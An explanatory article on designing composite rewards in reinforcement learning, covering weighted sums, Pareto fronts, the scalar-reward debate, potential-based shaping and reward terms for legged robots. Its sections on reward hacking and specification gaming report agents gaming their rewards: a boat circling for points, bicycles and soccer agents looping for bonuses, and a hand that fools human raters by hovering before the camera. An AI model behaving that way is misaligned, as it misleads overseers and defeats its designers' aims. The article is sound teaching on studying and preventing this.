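# Composite rewards: combining safety, accuracy and efficiency in one training score

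## What a composite reward is and what its weights do

A composite reward is a single score that combines two or more measures of how well a system performs. Designers use such scores in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to earn higher numbers. A delivery robot's score might combine speed, collisions and battery use, and a language model's might combine the correctness of an answer with its length. The training algorithm works only with the combined number, so how the designer combines the measures largely determines how much of one the finished system will give up for another.

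A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions or words, and is now usually a neural network. The reward function is the formula that scores each step or each answer during training, and the return is the sum of those rewards over a whole run, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a system moving across a grid earns +10 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step. A five-step route then returns 6 and an eight-step route returns 3, so training favours the shorter one. Even this simple formula combines two aims, reaching the goal and taking few steps, and the values 10 and 1 set how much each counts relative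 to the other.

Most training algorithms need one number because they improve a policy by working out which of two policies is better. Two single returns can always be compared this way, but two lists of returns may not be. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that if one policy is safer and the other faster, nobody can say which is optimal without further information about priorities. The composite reward supplies that information in advance. Even among methods designed for several reward functions, the principal approaches still look for the best policy under one number built from the individual rewards, according to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

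### Weights as exchange rates

The usual way to build that number is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the components, the separate measures that go into the score, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. A weight is how much one unit of its component adds to the total. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals. The components are the kilos of each mineral, the weights are the day's prices, and the sum is the value of the haul in money. A weighted sum is the right formula there because a market exchanges one mineral for another at a fixed rate. It is also convenient, because weighting the rewards at every step and adding them up gives the same result as totalling each component over the run and weighting the totals. A problem with five components therefore becomes an ordinary problem with one, which standard algorithms can solve unchanged.

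When a designer adds safety and speed into one score, the weights determine how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. The ratio w₁/w₂ is the number of units of the second component that make up for losing one unit of the first. Doubling every weight doesn't change which policy scores highest, because the ratios stay the same. If only one weight is doubled, half as much of that component is needed to make up for a given loss elsewhere.

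For example, the reward for a delivery robot could combine safety, scored from 0 to 10 with weight w, and speed, measured in metres per second with weight 1 − w. In this example, training can produce only three policies. Policy A drives fast and is unsafe, policy B is perfectly safe because the robot never leaves the depot, and policy C drives at a moderate pace.

| Policy | Safety | Speed (m/s) | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.5, speed in km/h |
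|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13.8 |

Policy C scores highest only when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The weight w sets how many units of speed a point of safety is worth. Moving from A to C adds six points of safety and loses four units of speed, which raises the score only if a point of safety is worth more than two thirds of a unit of speed. Moving from C to B adds four points of safety and loses six units of speed, which raises the score only if a point of safety is worth more than one and a half units of speed.

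The last column shows the effect of measuring speed in kilometres per hour. The robot and the equal weights are unchanged, but the speed values are 3.6 times as large, so the reckless policy A now wins. For C to win on the new scale, w must lie between about 0.71 and 0.84. Readers therefore can't judge whether equal weights mean equal importance without knowing the units, and they can't tell what a designer valued from a list of weights published without the typical size of each component.

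Designers sometimes choose a weight for the trade-off it implies. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models that search for documents before they answer. The score is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right documents, also from 0 to 1. The search bonus is a shaping reward, which guides learning without being part of the final aim. Because the bonus can't exceed 0.25, a fully correct answer always scores higher than a fully wrong one, regardless of how well the model searched. This isn't guaranteed for a better answer over a worse one when both are partly correct. For example, an answer worth 0.3 after a perfect search scores 0.55, which is higher than an answer worth 0.5 after a search that made no progress.

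More often, engineers set the weights by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe this process in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The engineer guesses some rewards and penalties, trains a policy, watches it, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They call the process semi-blind because it stops at the first acceptable result and leaves most weightings untried. Their evidence includes two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study got acceptable results from a single hand-made reward, but a later one tried several reward formulas and settings and found better policies.

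Tuning is hard partly because outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights. An engineer cannot double a generating plant's power output by doubling the weight on power. Raising the robot's w from 0.41 to 0.59 has no effect, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 keeps the robot parked permanently. Hayes and colleagues also object that this process leaves the trade-offs to the wrong people. When a reservoir must supply power and irrigation without flooding a town, the engineer who sets the flood penalty is guessing at a preference that belongs to the government. After training, the combined score hides that guess. If a household robot smashes a vase, a system with one learned value can show only that swerving would have lowered that value by, say, 3.451. Separate components could show that swerving would have saved the vase at a 0.5% higher risk of bumping into the dog, and the owner could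 then say whether the estimate or the priority was wrong.

### Good compromises that no weight selects

Every sensible choice lies on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no component can improve without another getting worse. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an outcome on the front, but some outcomes there cannot be reached however the weights are tuned.

Suppose the moderate policy C is a little worse than before and scores 4 on both components. It is still on the Pareto front of the three policies, because A is less safe and B is slower. Its weighted score is 4 at every value of w. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, the value both reach at w = 0.5, so no weight selects C. On a graph with safety on one axis and speed on the other, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can reach only the points on the outer edge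 of the figure, called the convex hull. Roijers and colleagues show the same problem with their mine example. An owner with two clients may prefer the site that yields some of both minerals, but if that site is a little poorer than the others, it will not be the most valuable at any pair of prices.

How much this matters depends on whether random choices are acceptable. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B averages 5 on safety and 5 on speed, which beats C on both. Alternating between options can have the same effect. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If later rewards are not discounted too heavily, switching between the first two actions beats always taking the third. If only averages over many runs matter, mixtures of policies that some weighting selects are enough, and the gap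 in the front is harmless.

Often the result of each run matters, not only the average over many runs. The coin-tossing robot is never moderately safe, because it races through the streets on half its days and delivers nothing on the other half. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter with a relaxed employer, who can offset late days against early ones, with a commuter who is fined for each late arrival and needs to be on time every day. They also rule out random choices in controlling a dam, where one such choice could open the gates and drain the reservoir onto the town below. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor may choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. In cases like these, a weighted sum can exclude the compromise that the people concerned would choose.

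A composite reward can also use formulas other than a weighted sum. A gate counts one component only if another has reached a set level. With a constraint, training maximises one component while keeping another within a limit. A product multiplies the components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole reward zero.

With a product, the order of averaging and multiplying matters. If the designer averages each score across the robot's runs and then multiplies, the coin toss scores 25 and C scores 16. If the designer multiplies within each run and then averages, the coin toss scores 0 and C still scores 16. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, which is one reason few designers have to think about it.

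### The dispute over a single scalar reward

Researchers have disagreed about whether one number per step (a "scalar" reward, as opposed to a list or "vector") can ever be enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In the paper's example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger must perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals about the location. *Reward is enough* discusses conflicting aims only briefly, saying that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. A footnote distinguishes the proposal from co-author Richard Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. The older claim is the relevant one for designing composite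 rewards because it concerns which goals a reward can express, rather than which abilities might develop from pursuing one.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted combination misses the concave parts of the Pareto front. A scalar also cannot represent a strict order of priority, in which speed counts only between policies that are equally safe. Silver and colleagues had defended the scalar as the general case and treated multiple objectives as a special one. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, because a scalar is a list with one entry. In practice, they add, a system that keeps its reward components separate can change its behaviour quickly when people's priorities change, explain which trade-offs led to a decision, and refer an unfamiliar trade-off to a human.

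Part of their case is that animals have hunger, thirst, pain and social needs, and no known brain signal merges them all. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is critical of the reward hypothesis, concedes that having many drives does not refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and it can take hunger into account if food matters more to a hungry animal. On this view, the goals that are hard to reduce to one number are those with a particular form, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set limit.

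Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly where the boundary runs. They start from a designer's preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a scalar reward for each step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the classical theory of rational choice:

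- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for apple or chocolate to a coin toss for banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

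The fifth axiom concerns time. It requires, roughly, that adding the same event to the start of two histories may change the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, but not its direction.

Having several objectives does not in itself violate any of the five conditions. The paper's example is an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If its designer's preferences meet the conditions, some scalar reward captures those preferences. The theorem does not show that this reward is a weighted sum of the measures the designer has.

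Constraints do break the axioms. Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible while its average safety is at least 4, and let C be the policy that scores 4 on both. C is preferable to A because C meets the limit and A does not. Now mix each of them half and half with the parked policy B. The mixture with A averages 5 on safety and 5 on speed, and the mixture with C averages 7 and 2. Both meet the limit, but the mixture with A is faster, so it is now preferable. Independence forbids this reversal. The best policy under this limit follows A on six days out of ten and B on the other four. A scalar reward never requires such randomness, because at least one of its best policies is always deterministic.

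A strict priority for safety violates continuity instead. If no amount of speed makes up for even a small loss of safety, there is no break-even gamble. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple condition under which such preferences need a reward with two entries. It also shows that the best policies there keep many of the convenient properties of the scalar case, unlike the best policies under constraints.

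A scalar reward can sometimes express more if the system keeps a record of the past. Roijers and colleagues consider a rule that scores each run by the lower of its two totals. At the last step, the system can add (4, 4) or (0, 5) to its totals. If the totals so far are (3, 3), the first option is better; if they are (5, 0), the second is. No fixed reward for that step gives the right choice in both cases, but a reward that depends on the running totals does. Tracking those totals makes the problem much larger, sometimes too large to solve. The dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest. Silver and colleagues are right that one number can express many trade-offs, including ones that are not simple sums, but their critics are right that a sum with fixed weights, the formula designers mostly use, can express neither a hard limit nor a strict priority.

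### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In practice, the components of a composite reward are usually proxies, measurable stand-ins for things that are hard to measure. For example, a video site that wants satisfied users counts clicks or minutes watched. Combining proxies into one number loses still more information about what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores used to train language models as a lossy compression of human aims, in which quite different behaviours receive the same score. A checker that looks only at the result, for instance, may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

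Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen next. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The same paper gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails as proof of dead rats, and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often very large gaps between the measure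 and the goal occur.

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whether the proxy is hackable depends only on the weights given to the rooms. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy values each at 1, no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy score while lowering the true one. If the kitchen is truly worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward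 (2.5 against 3).

Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may follow any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. So if the wrong weights in a composite reward change that ranking, the system can in principle raise its score while lowering the true reward. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in a correction to the original theorem.

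The definition is strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training might never encounter them. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to ordinary usage. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts such a proxy as hackable if fully optimising it produces a policy that scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy.

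Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often wrong weights do damage in practice. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Four of the rewards were misweighted, meaning they had the right components in the wrong proportions. Another four used a wrong measure for the right concept or left a concern out, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained policies on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one.

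In one traffic task, the true aim included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to let a car merge onto the motorway. Larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, where it no longer slowed the many cars on the main road. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never reached its destination. Across the nine rewards, the true score fell in five. Only one of the five involved misweighting, although longer training on the misweighted reward in the video game also eventually lowered the true score. Nine hand-built rewards are a small sample, but in these tasks measuring the wrong thing did more damage than giving the right thing the wrong weight.

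## Bonuses for partial progress in bicycle, soccer and boat-racing agents

If a reward counts only the finished task, a system has almost nothing to learn from early in training. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and on a long task random actions may never reach the goal. Every run then gets much the same score, even when some policies are slightly better than others. Designers therefore often add shaping rewards, such as a small bonus for each step towards the destination. This creates a composite reward with one component for arriving and another for approaching, and the bonus for approaching may be easier to collect.

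### The circling bicycle and the soccer agent

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent (a system that learns by acting) to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since each lap earned the bonus on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable on a bicycle, so the behaviour was easy to keep up.

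*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar problem with a soccer agent that earned a bonus for touching the ball. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that such an agent may learn to touch the ball, break contact and touch it again, because this earns more reward than trying to win the game. In both cases the agent can earn the bonus, undo its progress with little penalty and earn the bonus again.

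Course slides from Brown University (2024) discuss a variant in which the bicycle earns its bonus for staying upright, and they mention careful scaling of the two rewards as a possible but tricky fix. A simplified bicycle problem in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows how even a small bonus can fail. The bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last. Each step forwards or backwards earns −1, and the final step into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forwards along the row, one step forwards and one step back earn a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the bicycle gains by going back and forth for as long as the run lasts.

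A bonus below 2 would have been safe here, because the two steps together carry a penalty of 2. With no step penalty, any bonus would let the agent gain reward by repeating the loop. In a task with thousands of states, the designer may not know which loops exist.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that avoids this problem without any tuning. The designer gives every state (a full description of the agent's situation) a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

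F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. By the theorem, adding F to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the potentials are poor estimates.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its three bonuses, each discounted for its delay, add up to

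[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For a run of n steps the same cancellation leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a state with potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the total approaches the same value as γⁿ shrinks towards zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so F adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking.

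Klassen's example has no discounting (γ = 1). The four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9. A step forwards along the row still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3.

| | No bonus | +3 for each step forwards | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forwards | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forwards and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
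| Straight from the first position to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

The potential-based bonus leaves the loop's total reward unchanged. It adds 9 to the total for every route from the first position to the goal, including the direct one.

With discounting, a penalty equal to the bonus doesn't quite cancel it. If γ is 0.9, a bonus of 3 followed one step later by a penalty of 3 is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, so the agent again gains by looping. The γ in the formula removes this gain. Moving from the first position to the second now gives a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and moving back gives a penalty of 3, which discounting reduces to 2.7.

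Unlike other weights, the weight on such a bonus doesn't determine how much of one goal the agent should give up for another. Multiplying F by 10 is the same as multiplying every potential by 10, and the theorem holds for any potentials. The weight can still affect how quickly the agent learns.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary, though in a limited sense. Apart from a rescaling of the original reward, any added reward that breaks the condition will make a worse policy score highest in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. The designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out. For example, Klassen's bicycle could safely earn 3 for each step forwards if it had no way of turning back, but the designer would have to be sure of that.

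### Choosing the potentials

The theorem allows any potentials, but some help learning far more than others. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for agents that keep a table of estimated values, adding the bonus F has the same effect as starting the table at the potentials instead of at zero. The potentials thus act as a first guess about which states are good. Experience later corrects this guess, but a bad guess makes learning take longer.

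The ideal potential of a state is the return the best policy would earn from there. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. When the agent had to collect flags in a set order, the potential also took into account how many flags it had collected.

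In harder tasks, nobody may have such an estimate, and computing the ideal potential would mean solving the task first. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, and this estimate improves during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets the potentials from a model trained on images and text. Both methods change the potentials during training, but Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds if the potential added on arriving in a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it.

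Attempts to extend the theorem to every kind of bonus have been less successful. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one, but that in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian's group proposed fading the bonus out instead, so that only the original reward remains by the end of training.

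Many designers still write bonuses without the formula, including in published rewards for self-driving cars. Language models now write such bonuses too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. An agent can't collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still make the wrong route score higher. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward an agent more for continuing than for finishing.

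### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation leaves one term from the end of the run, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which can cause trouble when runs end in different places. Suppose, without discounting, that a run can end at the goal, which earns 5 and has potential 0, or in a nearby dead end, which earns nothing and has potential 9. The leftover term makes the dead end worth 9, more than the goal's 5. The standard fix, from Grześ (2017), is to give every final state a potential of zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that this weakens the guidance. If only the goal earns a reward, all runs that miss it again have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

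Setting potentials to zero at the end of a run can also produce odd rewards on single steps. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Machines*, describe an agent that fetches coffee and should not break the decorations, which ends the run. The agent's potentials are negative before the end, so the jump to zero gives it a bonus of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one. Every way of ending the run brings the same discounted total in bonuses, so breaking decorations is still not the best policy, but an agent in the middle of training hasn't learned that yet.

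Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters in practice. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to the opposite corner within 324 steps, seeing only the cells near it. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap crossed the grid, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, with less for slower attempts. They compared this plain reward with two versions that added potential-based bonuses, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. A fourth version rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance and had no penalty for moving away, much like the first bicycle reward. Each version had ten training runs of three million steps. The table gives the results for the lava task when the agent had a seven-by-seven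 view.

| Reward in training | Final success rate | Training runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Goal plus straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Goal plus shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Goal plus one-way bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The one-way bonus also failed in all ten runs of a second task, where a wall replaced the lava. The agent circled in nearly every attempt. Attempts that ran out of time collected more than 11 points in bonuses, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. This is the clearest result in the study, because the straight-line potential used the same distances and differed only in the form of the bonus.

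The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent through the gap, which the agent with the plain reward often failed to find. Its advantage over the plain reward was borderline in the results above and clearer when the agent saw only five by five cells. In the lava task, the straight-line potential had no detectable benefit over the plain reward and more than doubled the early deaths, for the same reason that applies to the broken decorations. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forwards earned about 0.12. The bonuses for dying and for succeeding add up to the same discounted total over a whole attempt, but the training algorithm learns largely from single steps and short stretches. For a physical robot, the early deaths would be real crashes, which a guarantee about the best policy does not prevent.

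An agent can also stop learning before it reaches the best policy. In the task with the wall and the smaller view, three of ten training runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, whereas all ten with the plain reward did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of negative potentials, which give the agent a tiny bonus even for standing still. In the failed runs, attempts that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 points before discounting, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. So they raised the potential of every state before the end by 1, which gave standing still a small penalty. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, had studied such shifts, which keep the best policy but alter learning. Two of the ten new runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown. The tasks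 were small and the agent had no memory, so the failure rates may not carry over to other systems, but learning can fail even when the guarantee holds.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training. It leaves open the question of how fast a reward can change without making learning unstable.

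### CoastRunners and a reward with nothing to protect

The theorem compares the written reward with and without the bonus. If that reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants, a potential-based bonus doesn't correct it. The best-known example of such a reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

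Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns no points directly. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The training worked in the sense that the agent found a policy with a very high return, but this was reward hacking because the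 agent earned that return without racing.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies the boat-racing case differently, treating the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That is a fair description if the true reward was for finishing the race and the targets were encouragement along the way. But OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing, and the agent trained only on the score. Adding a potential-based bonus to that score would have left circling in the lagoon with the same advantage over racing.

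The theorem could have helped only if the researchers had first written a reward for finishing the race. They could then have replaced the points for targets with a potential based on distance along the course, so that each lap of the lagoon would have returned the boat to the same potential and earned it no lasting gain. But they would have needed to know that scoring points was different from finishing the race, which they noticed only after watching the agent.

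Potential-based shaping also doesn't correct a faulty reward when there is no loop to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A well-chosen potential might only have helped it learn to flip the block sooner.

For cases like the boat race, OpenAI suggested letting agents imitate human players, having people rate the agent's behaviour, or training on many similar games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei thought that even a little human feedback might have stopped the circling. But people who rate behaviour can also be misled. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and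 the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the evaluator.

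## Walking robots and their rewards of many components

A walking robot rewarded only for speed could drag a leg, knock its knees on the ground or make its motors vibrate. Engineers usually add a penalty for each fault, so the composite reward ends up with many components. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) counted between 6 and 14 components in each of five earlier rewards for legged robots. They report that designing the components and tuning their weights often takes several months.

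### One time step of a published reward

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward with nine components for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. The team trained the robot's policy in a simulator that ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Fifty times a second, the policy received a commanded speed and turning rate and set a target position for each joint. Training took less than 20 minutes, and the physical robot then walked using the policy, including up and down stairs.

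The table lists the components, with a worked example for one invented time step. The command is to walk forwards at 1 m/s without turning, and the robot is moving at 0.8 m/s. Sums run over all twelve joints.

| Component | Formula | Weight | Example step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 1 | error of 0.2 m/s | +0.852 |
| Commanded turning rate | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 0.5 | error of 0.1 rad/s | +0.480 |
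| Vertical speed | −speed² | 4 | 0.1 m/s | −0.040 |
| Rolling and pitching | −(roll rate² + pitch rate²) | 0.05 | 0.2 rad/s each | −0.004 |
| Joint motion | −sum of (speed² + acceleration²) | 0.001 | 1 rad/s and 5 rad/s² per joint | −0.312 |
| Joint torque | −sum of torque² | 0.00002 | 10 Nm per joint | −0.024 |
| Jerky actions | −sum of (change in target position)² | 0.25 | 0.1 rad per joint | −0.030 |
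| Body contacts | −number of contacts | 0.001 | one knee touches the ground | −0.001 |
| Time in the air | seconds in the air − 0.5, for each foot | 2 | no foot lands | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.92 |

Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so the robot earns 0.92 × 0.02, or about 0.018, for that step. A full run lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps.

The two tracking components follow a bell curve. The speed component is 1 when the robot matches the command exactly, 0.37 when it is 0.5 m/s off and 0.02 when it is 1 m/s off. Most penalties use squared values, so doubling a joint's torque quadruples its penalty. Torque has by far the smallest weight, but its values are large. If all twelve motors produced their maximum of 40 Nm, the torque penalty would rise from 0.024 to 0.384.

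The contact component penalizes a knee or shank touching something, or a foot hitting a vertical surface. At the printed weight, one contact in every step lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.016 m/s when the speed is otherwise perfect, so this component does little to protect the knees. If the robot's main body touches the ground, the run ends. The last component applies when a foot lands. Landing after 0.4 seconds in the air would subtract 0.2 from the total, and landing after 0.6 seconds would add 0.2. Rudin and colleagues included it because longer steps look better.

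Even with nine reward components, the robots often dragged a leg or held their bodies too high or too low until the researchers tuned the weights, though they always learned to trot. The tuned reward worked unchanged on another ANYmal model and on an ANYmal carrying an arm. The Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, needed a lower torque penalty. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

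### When standing still scores best

Suppose the robot in the example ignores the command and stands still. It earns 0.018 for speed and the full 0.5 for not turning, and it loses 0.024 for the torque that holds it up. The total is 0.49, while walking earned 0.92. But if each joint accelerated at 8 rad/s² instead of 5 during walking, the penalty for joint motion would grow to 0.78 and walking would earn 0.45, less than standing still.

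Real legs accelerate much harder than that. A joint that swings 0.3 radians to either side twice a second reaches about 47 rad/s². At the printed weight, the penalty for that one joint would peak at 2.2, more than the reward for perfect tracking. The robots learned to trot, so the weight is probably a misprint or applies to measurements on another scale. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar reward for the A1, taken from Isaac Lab, a software package for training robots in simulation. That reward's weight on squared acceleration is 0.00000025, 4,000 times smaller.

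Researchers have often found that a walking robot learns to stand still when the penalties in its reward are too high. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that the robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high. *RMA* (2021), which describes a method for helping legged robots adapt to new terrain, reports that a robot trained on the full reward from the start also stayed in place because of the penalties on joint movement.

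If standing still scores higher than any way of walking, the weights are wrong and the designer has to change them. Hwangbo and colleagues describe a different problem, in which standing is a local optimum. A good walk would score higher, but training improves a policy in small steps. Every small change from standing lowers the score, because the robot's first clumsy movements lose more to penalties than they gain from speed.

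### Adding the penalties later

Hwangbo and colleagues solved this by starting with weak penalties. They multiplied every penalty by a factor k and left the reward for the task itself at full strength. The factor began at 0.3, and after each round of training they raised it to the power 0.997:

k(next) = k^0.997

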